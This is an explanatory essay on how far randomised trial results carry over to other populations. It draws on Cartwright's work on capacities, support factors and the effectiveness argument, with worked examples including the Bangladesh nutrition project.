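# Exporting causal claims from a study population to a target setting

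## What a trial shows and what a user of it needs to know

Exporting a causal claim means using evidence that a cause produced an effect in one group of people, places or systems to predict what the cause will do in another. The study population is the group in which researchers measured the effect, under the conditions of their study. The target is the population and setting in which someone wants to use the cause, including how they would use it. Doctors export a causal claim whenever they prescribe a drug based on a trial in other patients, and governments do so when they copy one another's programmes. Statisticians, economists, epidemiologists and philosophers have worked on the problem, mostly under the names external validity, transportability and extrapolation.

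In a well-known study, the economists Michael Kremer and Edward Miguel found that deworming was a very cheap way to raise school participation in 75 primary schools in Busia, a poor farming region of western Kenya. J-PAL, a poverty research group, credits the evidence with contributing to programmes that have dewormed over 7 million children in 26 countries since 2009. J-PAL also reports that Busia has some of the highest worm infection rates in Kenya, partly because it lies beside Lake Victoria. In *Will This Policy Work for You?*, Cartwright (2012) describes a typical worry, that even if the study is excellent, a school district with few worms still has to find out whether it has any reason to expect the same gain.

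### How randomisation isolates a cause

For each person there are two possible outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it, and the effect on that person is the difference between them. Nobody can observe both. What researchers can hope to estimate is the average treatment effect (ATE), the mean outcome if everyone received the treatment minus the mean outcome if no one did:

ATE = E(Y(1)) − E(Y(0))

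where E stands for the mean over the people in question.

Comparing people who took a treatment with people who did not can give the wrong average effect. Suppose the treatment is a job training course, the outcome is weekly earnings, and half the people in an imaginary town enrol. The enrollees have more drive than their neighbours, and without the course they would have earned 110 on average, while their neighbours earn 100. The enrollees gain 20 from the course and the neighbours would have gained 10, so the true average effect is 15. The enrollees now earn 130 and the neighbours 100, so the raw comparison gives 30, which is 15 too high. Breen and Pan (2026), in *Bringing External Validity into Sociological Research*, give the general formula for this error, which has two parts. Baseline bias is the gap that would have existed without the course, here 10. Differential treatment effect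 bias is the gap in how much the two groups gain, multiplied by the share of people who went untreated, here 10 × 0.5 = 5.

A causal diagram shows the problem by drawing variables as points and direct causes as arrows between them. One arrow runs from training to earnings, and two more run from drive, one to training and one to earnings. Drive is a confounder, a common cause of treatment and outcome, so training and earnings would move together even if training had no effect. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-notation expresses the same distinction in symbols. E(Y | X = 1) is the mean of Y among people who have X = 1. E(Y | do(X = 1)) is the mean that Y would have if someone set X to 1 for everybody, whatever their drive. The average treatment effect is E(Y | do(X = 1)) − E(Y | do(X = 0)). In the imaginary town, this effect is 15, while the observed difference between trained and untrained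 people is 30.

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign the treatment at random. On the diagram, this replaces every arrow into X with one from a coin toss. Drive still raises earnings but no longer affects who trains, so it cannot produce a systematic difference between the two groups. The method's main attraction is that the researchers don't need to know that drive matters, or even that it exists.

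Deaton and Cartwright stress in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* that randomisation balances the other causes only in expectation, that is, on average over imaginary repetitions of the same trial. In any single trial, the difference in means equals the effect plus whatever imbalance chance has left. That imbalance tends to shrink as samples grow, but randomisation does not limit its size. Randomisation does provide a sound basis for calculating how large the chance error is likely to be. It protects against confounding only up to the moment of assignment. If participants refuse their assigned group, or doctors treat the two groups differently, confounding can return, which is why trials use placebos and do not tell patients and staff who received which treatment. In what follows, an ideal trial is one in which the groups differ in nothing relevant except the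 treatment and its consequences.

### Three claims that sound alike

Cartwright separates three causal claims that people make as if they were one when an ideal trial has a positive result: "it works somewhere", "it works in general" and "it will work for us". She finds all three in a single sentence by Esther Duflo and Michael Kremer, which starts with knowing "which programs work" and goes on to say that credible evaluations can give reliable guidance to governments and donors across borders.

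"It works somewhere" means that the treatment, given as the researchers gave it, caused the outcome in at least some members of the study population. It may still have harmed others, because a positive average effect can include both benefits and harms. *What are randomised controlled trials good for?* (Cartwright, 2009) gives the example of some antidepressants that have positive trial results, although people believe that they help some teenagers and harm others. An average effect of zero does not show that the treatment has no effect on anyone, since gains in one subgroup can cancel losses in another.

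A school board or a health ministry wants to establish that "it will work for us", meaning that the programme will produce the outcome in the target when implemented the way the target will in fact implement it. People usually get from a trial result to this conclusion by claiming that "it works in general". Cartwright, in *Predicting 'It Will Work for Us'*, tightens this middle claim into one about a stable tendency of the treatment to promote the outcome, which is much stronger than a claim that it had a good result in one place, or in three. Public bodies such as the US Department of Education's What Works Clearinghouse blur the difference in their names. They advertise programmes that work, but Cartwright (2011) remarks in a preprint for *Preventive Medicine* that they hold programmes that there is good reason to think worked somewhere.

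### What the trial measures

A few lines of algebra are enough to see why a trial on its own supports only "it works somewhere". Cartwright supposes that a causal law, L, fixes the outcome for every unit u in the study population, where a unit may be a person, a school or a village:

L: Y(u) = a(u) + b(u)X(u) + W(u)

Here X is the amount of treatment, a is the unit's baseline, W is the net contribution of all the other causes that simply add to the outcome, and b is how much a unit of treatment adds for that u. The equals sign is causal, meaning that the right side produces the left. The values of a, b and W can vary from one unit to the next. The form is simple, but Cartwright holds that the lessons carry over to more complicated ones.

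The trial's result, T, is the mean of Y in the treatment group, where X = x, minus the mean of Y in the control group, where X = x′. Substituting L for Y gives

T = {E(a | X = x) − E(a | X = x′)}
 + {x · E(b | X = x) − x′ · E(b | X = x′)}
 + {E(W | X = x) − E(W | X = x′)}

So far this is bookkeeping. It holds for any two groups under L, the enrollees and their neighbours included: the baseline bias of that example sits in the a and W lines, and the differential effect bias in the b line. Randomisation enters at the next step and nowhere else. If chance assigned X, then X is independent of a, b and W, so (in expectation) each of them has the same mean in both groups. The a terms cancel, the W terms cancel, and the common mean of b factors out:

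T = E(b) · (x − x′)

For a treatment that people either get or do not get, x is 1 and x′ is 0, and T is the mean of b, the average treatment effect. If T differs from zero, b differs from zero for at least some units, so X is one of the causes of Y in L.

The derivation started by taking L as the law of the study population, and no later step shows where else L holds. Randomisation affected how X relates to everything else only within the study. So the result is evidence about the target only if the target shares L, or at least has a law in which X appears. Anyone who wants to use the result has to find grounds for believing this outside the trial.

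Even if the target shared L, that would not be enough to export the effect size, because E(b) is an average over the units in the study. The term b stands in for all the conditions the treatment needs in order to act, and it is not a constant of nature, because units differ in whether they meet those conditions. Suppose b is 10 for units that meet them and 0 for the rest. Under the same law, the effect will be 5 in a study population where half the units meet them and 1 in a target where one in ten do. Cartwright says that if the distribution of b differs between the two populations, a matching average is "an accident of the numbers", and she expects the distributions will rarely match.

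People forget this even with famous results. The RAND health experiment, a large American trial of insurance plans, found that medical spending fell by 0.1 to 0.2 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in the patient's copayment. According to Deaton and Cartwright, health policy analysts then treated that figure almost as a universal constant. Later researchers argue that recent studies do not reproduce it and that even its basis in the original data is unclear.

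### Validity, efficacy and effectiveness

The standard vocabulary is older than this algebra. Donald Campbell introduced the distinction between internal and external validity in 1957, and Campbell and Stanley's *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963) gave it its classic form. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference in this particular experiment. External validity concerns which populations, settings, treatment variables and measurement variables the effect generalises to. Campbell and Stanley thought the question of external validity, like the problem of induction, could never be completely answered, and they noted that increasing one kind of validity often reduces the other. A test before the treatment, for instance, can make people more or less responsive to it, so that the measured effect differs from the effect on people who never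 took the test.

In *External Validity*, Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021) coded more than 1,000 randomly sampled articles from 12 social science journals. About 65 per cent mentioned external validity directly or indirectly, but very few discussed it separately.

Cartwright objects to the term itself because it conflates two questions that need different evidence. One is whether a trial in the target would find what the trial in the study population found. The other is what would happen in the target if someone used the treatment there outside any trial. The medical terms "efficacy" and "effectiveness" help to distinguish them. Efficacy is what a treatment does in ideal circumstances, such as those of a trial, and effectiveness is what it does in practice. But Cartwright (2011), in *A philosopher’s view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness*, warns that the circumstances of a trial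 are ideal for establishing that the treatment caused the outcome in somebody, but no better than any others as a base for extrapolation.

Even when the study sample happens to represent the target well, inferring effectiveness in the target from efficacy there requires three further assumptions. The first is that the policy changes the treatment and nothing else that matters. The second is that it does not introduce the treatment alongside other causes of the outcome, as a voluntary job training scheme does when it attracts the people most likely to benefit. The third is that it leaves intact the causal arrangement that made the treatment work. Cartwright thinks real policies usually violate all three.

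Findley and colleagues reserve "generalisability" for an inference from a sample to the population it came from, and "transportability" for an inference to a different population. Generalising from a truly random sample is mostly a statistical problem, but trials seldom have such a sample because they enrol volunteers or whoever is convenient. Breen and Pan treat generalising as a special and usually less demanding case of transporting. This seems right, since a volunteer sample can differ from its parent population in the same ways that two populations differ from each other.

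Even if a trial enrolled the entire target population, nobody could verify when it ended that the population would be the same next year in the respects that matter. The result also may not hold at scale, because the definition of the average treatment effect assumes that one person's outcome does not depend on who else gets the treatment, and that assumption can fail once everybody gets it. Trials in Tennessee showed that smaller classes improved reading scores. California then cut its class sizes almost in half, statewide, within about a year, and scores hardly moved. According to the widely accepted account that Cartwright reports, the sudden demand for twice as many teachers and classrooms lowered the quality of both, which offset any benefit from the smaller classes. In the equation, the policy changed W, which had cancelled out in the trial.

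### Why "similar" is not a test

The usual official advice is to check that the target resembles the study. The US Department of Education tells schools to look for successful trials in typical settings, including "school settings similar to yours". The Scottish body that grades medical evidence for the National Health Service asks that a study be "directly applicable to the target population". Both bodies are specific about what makes a good trial, but neither phrase comes with a list of the ways in which the settings must be alike. Without one, a reader cannot use the advice to rule anything in or out. Cartwright notes that British and American vending machines look identical, but an American machine will not dispense crisps for a pound coin.

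The list is hard to spell out. Moving to Opportunity was an American experiment that helped families leave poor neighbourhoods. Its analysts warned that the results extend only to people in high-rise public housing in the mid-1990s who had some interest in moving and were organised enough to complete an application, and only where their surroundings and motives were also similar. Cartwright calls this list a potpourri. It is unclear why it leaves out the cities' location. The items are at best indicators of the conditions that b stands for, and nobody has argued that they are good indicators. The demand for similarity is also awkward, because researchers randomise when they do not know the other causes of the outcome, but they need to know those causes to judge similarity.

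The probabilistic theory of causality holds that causes raise the probability of their effects when other influences are held fixed. This theory gives a definite meaning to the claim that a study population is "like yours". The target must have the same causal structure as the study population for this cause and effect, and it must contain at least one of the subgroups in which the treatment worked. Cartwright, who derives these conditions, concedes that they are too abstract to help much in deciding whether a given school meets them.

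A user does not need the target population to be similar to the study population, and should sometimes want it to be different. Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie argue in *Evidence-Based Policy*, as summarised in a World Bank blog post, that the trial average mixes people who gained a lot with people who gained little or lost, so a sensible policymaker would look for a better mix than the study had. Some treatments also work in settings quite unlike those of any study. The Heimlich manoeuvre clears blocked airways in almost anyone because it relies on structures that nearly all human bodies share. The study and target settings must share whatever makes the cause work, but they can be very different in other ways.

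Instead of similarity, Cartwright and Hardie ask for an argument with three premises: the policy played a positive causal role in the study, it can play the same role in the target, and the supporting factors it needs are present there for at least some people. A trial helps support the first premise. *Causal inference and random trials* (2013) quotes their claim that to "predict that it will work here", a user must know that the policy belongs to a causal principle that holds in the target.

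This suggests that the user should first ask whether the cause makes a stable contribution outside the study, because otherwise there is nothing to export. If it does, the user next has to identify the support factors hidden in b and check that they are present in the target and play the same role there; in a nutrition project in Bangladesh, copied from a successful Indian one, families often used the extra food to replace a child's usual share instead of adding to it. The user can then draw the differences between the two settings on a selection diagram, a causal diagram with extra nodes that mark them, and test formally whether the study results and observations from the target are together enough to determine the effect there. The last steps are to estimate the size of the effect and check how much the estimate would change if the assumptions behind it were somewhat wrong.

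## Deciding whether the cause has a stable contribution to export

When a magnet lifts a pin off a table, the Earth still pulls the pin down as before. That pull is gravity's contribution, and the pin's rise is the overall result. Cartwright uses this example to argue that a treatment's contribution can sometimes be exported from a study to a target, but the overall result seldom can, because other causes will be at work in the target.

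A cause has a capacity if it makes the same contribution whenever it is present, or whenever something properly triggers it. For example, masses attract other masses, and aspirin has a fairly stable tendency to relieve headaches. Cartwright set out the idea in her 1989 book *Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement*, and John Stuart Mill wrote of "tendencies" in a similar sense in the nineteenth century. Knowing a cause's capacity is not enough to predict the outcome. Cartwright and Efstathiou, in *Hunting Causes and Using Them*, imagine someone who has dropped a metal earring between the floorboards and wonders whether to buy a magnet. The magnet will certainly attract the earring, but the owner needs to know a lot more to predict that the earring will come out.

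### Contributions and how they combine

Physicists and economists often use what Cartwright (2007), in *Causal powers*, calls the analytic method. They first find out what a cause does in isolation, and then take that behaviour as its contribution when other causes are acting too. To isolate the cause, they need a Galilean experiment, which shields the cause from interference or lets them correct for it by calculation. To use the result elsewhere, they need a rule of composition, which specifies how separate contributions combine. In mechanics, for example, accelerations add as vectors, so an upward pull subtracts from a downward one.

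Galileo rolled balls down inclined planes. If we ignore friction and the ball's spin, a plane tilted at 30 degrees gives an acceleration of about 4.9 metres per second squared, half that of free fall, because the plane supports part of the ball's weight. Dividing by the sine of the angle removes the plane's influence and gives g, about 9.8. A century later, Leonhard Euler could put gravity's contribution into his calculations of the path of a cannonball through the air:

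acceleration = g (downwards) + air resistance (against the motion) + buoyancy (upwards)

Cartwright describes the exported quantity as the gravitational constant G, from which we can calculate g if we know the Earth's mass and radius. A ball that falls far enough through air reaches a steady speed, at which the other forces cancel gravity and the acceleration is zero. Gravity contributes 9.8 m/s² both in this fall and on the inclined plane, even though the ball's overall acceleration is zero in the fall and 4.9 m/s² on the plane.

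A policymaker who knew a contribution this well could predict the direction of change, since adding the cause shifts the outcome by its contribution, whatever the outcome would otherwise have been. This change is relative to what would have happened without the cause, which may differ from last year's outcome. Suppose reading scores are about to fall from 50 to 44 for unrelated reasons, and a programme adds 4. Scores end at 48, and a school that compares them with last year's will wrongly conclude that the programme did harm. Cartwright warns in *Evidence* that an effect size is only the treatment's contribution, and that the outcome also depends on everything else. To predict the outcome itself, a user needs the contributions of all the major causes and the rule for combining them. Engineers usually insist on having these, but Cartwright thinks nobody can assume them for policies on crime,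 education or public health.

If the treatment has no known capacity, exporting even the direction of its average effect requires shared causal laws and a suitable mix of subgroups. The mix matters unless the treatment acts in the same direction in every subgroup, a condition the philosopher John Dupré calls contextual unanimity. Someone who knows that the treatment makes a stable positive contribution can predict the direction without knowing the mix.

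### Stadium vendors and bicycle messengers

Economists call a parameter structural if they can measure it in one place and reuse it in another. The econometrician David Hendry defines structure as the basic features of an economy that stay the same under specified changes, which can include extending the sample to new cases. If b in the trial equation is structural over a range that includes the target, a user can apply its trial value to the target, as Euler did with gravity.

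In 2010, Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke offered a candidate, the intertemporal substitution elasticity of labour supply. It measures how much people change their hours of work when their pay changes temporarily. One study they cited, by Oettinger, examined how many vendors turned up to work at major league baseball games, where their expected earnings rise and fall with the size of the crowd. In another, by Fehr and Goette, bicycle messengers in Zurich received a higher commission rate for one month. Angrist and Pischke wrote that "small ball sometimes wins big games", meaning that narrow studies like these can yield a parameter with much wider uses.

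That is true only if such a parameter exists and the vendors' behaviour is an instance of it. Cartwright doesn't know whether it exists or, if it does, how widely it applies. She reports that Angus Deaton told her "structural parameters are in the eye of the beholder", and that Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, said in a 2010 paper that economics probably has few genuinely deep and stable parameters. These are expert opinions, not findings, but there are other reasons for doubt. Vendors can decide game by game whether to work, unlike employees on fixed hours. The elasticity does appear in life-cycle theory, which models how people spread work and spending over their lives, but that is a good reason to believe in a stable parameter only if the theory is credible, and it has much less support than the theory of forces Euler relied on.

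### Why the trial cannot show that its result is stable

The trial equation does not show where else its law holds. If a tutoring programme raises test scores by 6 points in a perfect trial, it may add 6 points almost anywhere, or only where there is a particular combination of local examinations, teachers and parents. The trial result would be the same in both cases, and enrolling more pupils would only make the 6-point estimate more precise.

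Cartwright says that trials can measure structural parameters but "cannot tell us that there is a structural parameter to be measured". Cartwright and Efstathiou make the same point about Galilean experiments, which remove interfering factors. Such an experiment establishes that the cause produces the effect without those factors, but it does not follow that the cause produces the effect when they are present. Studying the cause in a realistic setting does not solve the problem, because a result obtained with one set of interfering factors implies nothing about another set. In mechanics, a well-supported theory justifies the inference from one set of conditions to another. *What is this thing called 'efficacy'?* (Cartwright 2009) says that a randomised trial does nothing to establish such a theory, although people often export trial results as though it had.

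Cartwright distinguishes this problem from David Hume's problem of induction, the worry that past regularities do not guarantee anything about the future, which applies equally to everything we believe. She assumes that nature has general principles and that we can learn them. We often know enough about how a system works to expect that a particular policy will disrupt it, and this gives us a specific reason for doubt that Hume's problem does not.

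### Two ways in which stability fails

A causal law may depend on a local arrangement that the target lacks. Cartwright found three toasters on sale in Oxford that all brown bread when someone presses a lever, but they have different structures inside, though all were designed for the same job. She thinks the economy and society contain arrangements like these, which give rise to causal laws that hold only where the arrangement does. She once heard a famous advocate of randomised trials insist that the French are mostly like the English, so nobody needs to repeat an English trial in France. Cartwright points out in *Evidence, External Validity and Explanatory Relevance* that this may be true for many treatments, but anyone who relies on it in a particular case should have evidence for it.

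A policy can also destroy the arrangement it relies on. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that this is likely in economics, because people who expect the government to intervene will change their behaviour. A simplified version of the usual example, with invented numbers, shows how. Suppose that unemployment depends on how far inflation exceeds what people expected:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

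For years people have expected inflation of 2 per cent. Whenever it reached 4 per cent, unemployment fell from 5 per cent to 4, so in the records two extra points of inflation appear to reduce unemployment by one point. The government then commits itself permanently to 4 per cent inflation. People come to expect it, the term in brackets becomes zero, and unemployment returns to 5 per cent. Randomising would not have prevented the mistake. A central bank that raised inflation by surprise in randomly chosen years would have found the same one-point fall, and it would have been a real effect of surprise inflation.

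In this example, the 0.5 on unexpected inflation survives the change of policy. The critique is therefore compatible with structural parameters, but the user has to find the right one and consider what people will do once they know about the policy. Some economists despair of finding such stable relationships. According to Cartwright, Hendry thinks that economies change so quickly that yesterday's accurate causal model will be wrong today, and for forecasting he recommends simple models that adjust quickly after a change.

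### What counts as evidence of stability

The best evidence that a cause makes a stable contribution is a theory that covers the cause, the other major causes and the way they combine. We can tell that gravity still acts on a pin rising towards a magnet because we can calculate the magnet's pull and subtract it. The usual explanation of California's disappointing class-size programme, that poorer teaching offset the benefit of smaller classes, has the same form but is much weaker. Unless someone estimates independently how much the poorer teaching lowered scores, the flat scores are equally consistent with smaller classes having had no effect in California. Cartwright writes only that people seem to presume that scores would have been worse without the smaller classes. A user who can explain away any failure by naming an offsetting cause has not tested whether the contribution is stable.

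Where there is no such theory, knowledge of the mechanism can help. Many capacities depend on an underlying structure, so relying on them means betting that the structure is present and will stay intact. Someone who knows how a toaster works can open a new one and check whether the structure is there. In a lecture that Cartwright quotes, Deaton blames the poor record of thirty years of project evaluation in sociology, education and criminology on its focus on whether projects worked instead of why.

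Researchers can also vary the conditions on purpose, by randomly assigning schools to all four combinations of class size and teacher experience. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that smaller classes alone raise scores by 5 and inexperienced teachers alone lower them by 5. If contributions add, schools with both should score the same as schools with neither, so a difference near zero would support the additive rule. If schools with both scored 3 lower, smaller classes would be adding only 2 under inexperienced teachers, and their contribution would not be fixed. Repeating a trial in several similar places is a much weaker test, because the places may share the arrangement on which the effect depends.

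Many official guides give a policy their top grade if two good trials support it. Cartwright and Munro (2010), in *The limitations of randomized controlled trials*, object that a prediction that relies on a capacity needs much more evidence, of quite different kinds. It is harder to know how much is enough. Cartwright concedes that we have many well-studied methods for showing that a treatment worked somewhere, but no good systematic account of how to establish capacities. Her rule is that a trial result "can't count as evidence unless there's evidence that it's evidence". This could lead to an endless regress, but Cartwright answers that people stop at reasonable places all the time. For example, a glance at the monitor is usually enough to tell whether a security camera is working, even though the picture could be faked.

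### Invariance without powers

One can doubt that exporting a causal claim requires any appeal to capacities. The philosopher James Woodward characterises causal relationships by their invariance under intervention. An intervention changes one cause and leaves the others alone, except for any effects of that change. As Cartwright and Efstathiou present his view, a causal relationship must first be level invariant, which means that it still holds when an intervention changes the value of any cause in it. Air pressure affects both storms and barometers, so one can derive an equation that predicts storms from barometer readings. But if someone smashes the barometer while the pressure stays the same, the equation fails, so it does not describe a causal law. Cartwright has proved that, given some plausible axioms, this test picks out exactly the real causal laws from among the equations that one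 can derive from those laws.

A relationship can pass the test and still be open to Lucas's objection. Mill discussed the belief, held by contemporaries such as Auguste Comte, that being a woman made a person bad at leadership. Cartwright and Efstathiou suppose that this relationship held steadily for centuries as other influences on leadership varied, and so passed the test. Even then, the relationship could not have been used to predict what would happen once society changed how it raised and educated girls.

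Woodward's second requirement, modularity, is closer to what an exporter needs. A set of causal laws is modular if one can change any one of them without disturbing the others. Pearl's method for predicting the effect of an intervention relies on the same assumption, since it replaces the law for the treatment with a fixed value and keeps every other law as it was. Cartwright replies that this presupposes stable contributions. Her example is a charged particle near the Earth and near another charge:

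acceleration = GM/r² + εq₁q₂/r²

The first term is the contribution of the Earth's mass, M, and the second is that of the other charge, q₁, acting on the particle's own charge, q₂. In each term, r is the distance to the source of the force, and ε is a constant. The two terms add as vectors. To predict the effect of increasing q₁, we change the second term and keep the first, which assumes that the Earth's contribution does not depend on q₁.

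This reply seems right, but it also supports Woodward's account. If modularity amounts to stable contributions, a user with evidence of modularity can make the same predictions without believing in powers. Both accounts require evidence that the relationship holds over a range that includes the target and the planned policy, and neither supplies that evidence. Woodward's wording has a practical advantage because it prompts the user to ask which changes the relationship survives. The word "capacity" can suggest that a cause works everywhere, and Cartwright gives no firm rule for how wide its range must be. The philosopher Sandra Mitchell goes further and holds that any truth is useful for prediction if it is true where one wants to use it. Cartwright and Efstathiou answer that the user still has to find out which truths those are.

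### If social causes rarely have capacities

A more practical worry is that social causes may seldom make stable contributions. Mill thought that reasoning with tendencies worked in physics and political economy, but not in chemistry or in the study of society more generally. In chemistry, for example, the properties of water are not the sum of those of hydrogen and oxygen. Cartwright reports that the philosopher Julian Reiss doubts that tendencies are very common even in political economy. If he is right, many trial results are also not sums of separate contributions, and it makes no sense to ask how much the treatment contributed in a way that would carry over to another setting.

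Cartwright largely concedes this. She writes that causes often act holistically, only as parts of a whole arrangement, and that nobody should treat stable tendencies as the rule or even the default. She claims that where a cause does have a stable tendency, that tendency is the main way for a trial result to support a prediction elsewhere. Given Reiss's doubt, a user should start out sceptical and ask for positive evidence of a stable tendency, though the doubt does not show that any particular treatment lacks one.

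Without that evidence, a user can still bet that the target shares the study's causal laws and has a suitable mix of subgroups. Cartwright and Reiss both prefer to build a causal model for the particular case. Ideally, the model lists every important cause that will be present once the policy is in place, including any the policy introduces, and provides a way to calculate their combined effect. The trial result is only a small part of what goes into it. Cartwright admits that there is no set procedure for building these models and that people often don't know how to proceed.

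## Finding the support factors the cause needs in the target

Even a cause with a well-established capacity needs other conditions to act. Centuries of physics support the claim that magnets attract iron, but Cartwright and Stegenga (2011) point out in *A Theory of Evidence for Evidence-Based Policy* that nobody would hire an industrial magnet to clear a heap of rubbish without first checking what is in it. If the heap is paper and plastic, the magnet will do nothing. The iron is a support factor, meaning a condition other than the cause itself that must be present for the cause to contribute to the effect.

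### Causes as parts of a larger condition

The philosopher J. L. Mackie gave this idea its standard form in 1965. He argued that what we ordinarily call a cause is an INUS condition, which is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the effect. For example, a lit match is insufficient for a bonfire, because the fire also needs brush and logs. The match is a necessary part of that combination, because the brush and logs would not light without it. Together, the match, brush and logs are sufficient, but they are unnecessary, because someone could make a fire with a cigarette lighter, straw and packing cases instead.

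Epidemiologists draw the same idea as a set of pies. Each pie is a combination of factors that is enough to cause a disease, and each slice is one factor. One pie for lung cancer might contain smoking and certain genes and habits, while another contains work in a coal mine and no smoking. A smoker who lacks one of the other slices will not get cancer through the first pie. Cartwright and Stegenga include a slice in each pie for the factors nobody has identified yet.

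Mackie was thinking of effects that either happen or don't. Reading scores and body weight come in degrees, so Cartwright speaks of INUS contributors, which belong to a combination of factors that is sufficient for a contribution to the outcome. She also thinks most policies are only partial causes. Mexico's Progresa programme, for example, paid mothers on condition that they attended prenatal care, had their children's nutrition monitored and kept their children in school. About thirty countries have adopted similar schemes. Santiago Levy, who created Progresa, has said that such a scheme will obviously fail in many of the places that want one. In some of them, the clinics that families would have to attend do not exist.

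In the trial equation, b stands for support factors like these clinics. Researchers usually observe something less direct, an effect modifier. A variable is an effect modifier if the size of the effect differs across its values. A support factor can be an effect modifier, but so can a variable that is merely a sign of a support factor. For example, a programme may work better in one district than in another only because more families in the first district live near a clinic.

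### The effectiveness argument

The three premises that Cartwright and Hardie ask for are:

1. The policy played a causal role in producing the outcome in the study.
2. The policy can play the same role in the target.
3. The support factors it needs are present in the target for at least some people.

It follows that the policy will contribute to the outcome in the target for at least some people. Cartwright (2011), in *Predicting What Will Happen When We Act. What Counts for Warrant?*, offers this as the valid argument from a trial to such a conclusion that assumes the least. The trial supports only premise 1, so if premise 2 or 3 is false, the trial is no evidence about the target, however well the researchers ran it.

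Cartwright thinks a user needs a good deal of theory to support premise 2. Many advocates of trials distrust theory and would prefer to run more trials in more varied places. She agrees that this helps, but asks what reasoning justifies extending the results to a new place. If it is simple induction, its strength depends on the subject. One good measurement of an electron's charge holds for every electron, the colour of one bird sometimes holds for its species, and the causal role of a social programme may depend on an intricate local combination of factors. Cartwright would rather have the user openly assert that the role is the same in the target, so that everyone can see what they are relying on.

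Establishing premise 3 requires theory to identify the support factors and local knowledge to find out whether they are present. Cartwright (2013), in *Knowing what we are talking about*, specifies that a complete set of support factors must be present in the same individuals. This is easy to overlook when using population-wide statistics. For example, a tutoring programme might work only for pupils who have both a quiet room and a parent at home in the evening. If half the pupils in a town have only the room and the other half have only the parent, both factors are common but the programme will help nobody.

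Cartwright's rule is that the argument's conclusion can have no more warrant than its shakiest premise. It will usually have less. Suppose a user is 95 per cent sure of premise 1 and 70 per cent sure of each of the other two, and the three are independent. The chance that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 47 per cent. A flawless trial would make premise 1 certain, but this would raise the chance to only 49 per cent. Studying the target more closely could raise it much further.

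### A good mix of conditions

The argument supports only a modest conclusion, because a policy can help some people in the target and still do little good on average, or do harm. The average effect depends on how many people are in each set of conditions. In an invented example, a reading programme raises scores by 10 points for pupils who have all the support factors it needs and has no effect for pupils who lack some of them. In adverse conditions, such as when it replaces lessons from an excellent teacher, it lowers scores by 5 points.

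| Conditions | Effect | Share in the study | Share in the target | Share in the target after adding support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | +10 | 70% | 20% | 50% |
| Support missing | 0 | 25% | 50% | 20% |
| Adverse | −5 | 5% | 30% | 30% |
| **Average effect** | | **6.75** | **0.5** | **3.5** |

The study average is 0.70 × 10 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.05 × (−5) = 6.75. Under the same causal law, the programme's average in the target is 0.20 × 10 + 0.50 × 0 + 0.30 × (−5) = 0.5. The last column shows that the average rises to 3.5 if the school finds out what the unsupported pupils lack and supplies it to 30 of the 50 per cent. If the school also stops giving the programme to the pupils it harms, the average over all pupils rises to 5.

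A school that expected 6.75 points would be badly disappointed, but turning the programme down because of the 0.5 would also be a mistake, since a fifth of its pupils stand to gain 10 points. So the school should look for a better mix of conditions than the study's, in which the programme harmed one pupil in twenty. Cartwright quotes the economist Edward Leamer, who compares relying on averages to saying that justice was done on average when a lawyer lost cases he should have won as a young man and later won cases he should have lost.

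### Tamil Nadu and Bangladesh

The Tamil Nadu Integrated Nutrition Project began in southern India in 1980. It covered the rural parts of the districts with the worst nutrition, about half the state, home to some 9 million people. Health workers weighed children to detect malnutrition, and health centres provided food as a kind of medicine. Above all, the workers taught mothers to feed their children better with what they already had. Malnutrition fell quickly. According to Cartwright, World Bank evaluators attributed half to three-quarters of the fall in the project areas to this project and other nutrition programmes there.

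The World Bank modelled the Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project on the earlier project in Tamil Nadu, and approved a $59.8 million credit for it in 1995. According to the World Bank's *Project Performance Assessment Report Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project* (2005), work started in six sub-districts in 1996 and had spread to 59 of the country's 480 by the time the project closed in 2002. Local women weighed children under two every month, advised mothers, and gave extra food to malnourished pregnant women and to children who were severely malnourished or growing too slowly. The targets included cutting severe malnutrition among children under two by 40 per cent and moderate malnutrition by 25 per cent. These targets were ambitious, but Tamil Nadu had come close to similar ones.

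The project's own monitoring showed large falls in severe malnutrition, and the Bank decided to expand the project nationally before anyone had evaluated it thoroughly. Surveys that compared project areas with control areas were much less encouraging. For instance, pregnant women gained as much weight as planned in both the project and control areas. Cartwright cites a 2003 assessment by Save the Children UK, which concluded that malnutrition was equally common in programme and non-programme areas after six years. However, carers in the programme areas generally knew more about looking after children.

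Cartwright explains the disappointment by trying out three principles that India and Bangladesh might have shared. The planners presumably relied on the simplest:

**Principle 1.** Better nutritional knowledge in mothers, plus food that the project supplies for extra feeding, improves children's nutrition.

This was true in Tamil Nadu and false in Bangladesh. Bangladeshi families often gave a child the project's food in place of the child's usual share, which went to someone else in the family. So a better candidate is:

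**Principle 2.** Better nutritional knowledge in mothers, plus extra feeding of children, improves children's nutrition.

The trouble with this one is the mothers. In rural Bangladesh men do the shopping, and a sizeable minority of women live with a mother-in-law who is in charge of the women's side of the household. Howard White, who wrote the World Bank's assessment, called this the mother-in-law factor. Cartwright therefore arrives at:

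**Principle 3.** Better nutritional knowledge improves a child's nutrition if the people who have it give the child extra food, control what food the household buys and how it shares that food, and put the child's interests first in doing so.

### Levels of abstraction

Each principle is more abstract than the one before. "Extra feeding" is a more abstract description than "food from the project", and the food may or may not satisfy it. Cartwright compares this to geometry. The shortest path between two points is a straight line on a flat surface, but on a sphere it follows a great circle, such as the equator. "Take the shortest path" is good advice on both surfaces, while "follow a great circle" makes sense only on the sphere. Abstract principles tend to hold more widely than concrete ones, but the user then has to find out what satisfies the abstract description in the target. Cartwright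 calls this having a ladder between the levels. Supplying food was a way of feeding children more in Tamil Nadu but often wasn't in Bangladesh, so the Indian result was not evidence for a plan that treated supplying food as the same thing as feeding children more.

This also helps the user, because very different actions can satisfy the same description. If the principle requires extra feeding, workers might achieve it by having children eat at the feeding sessions. If it requires that whoever controls the food be informed, workers can advise fathers and grandmothers as well as mothers. The national project that followed reportedly did try harder to reach other family members.

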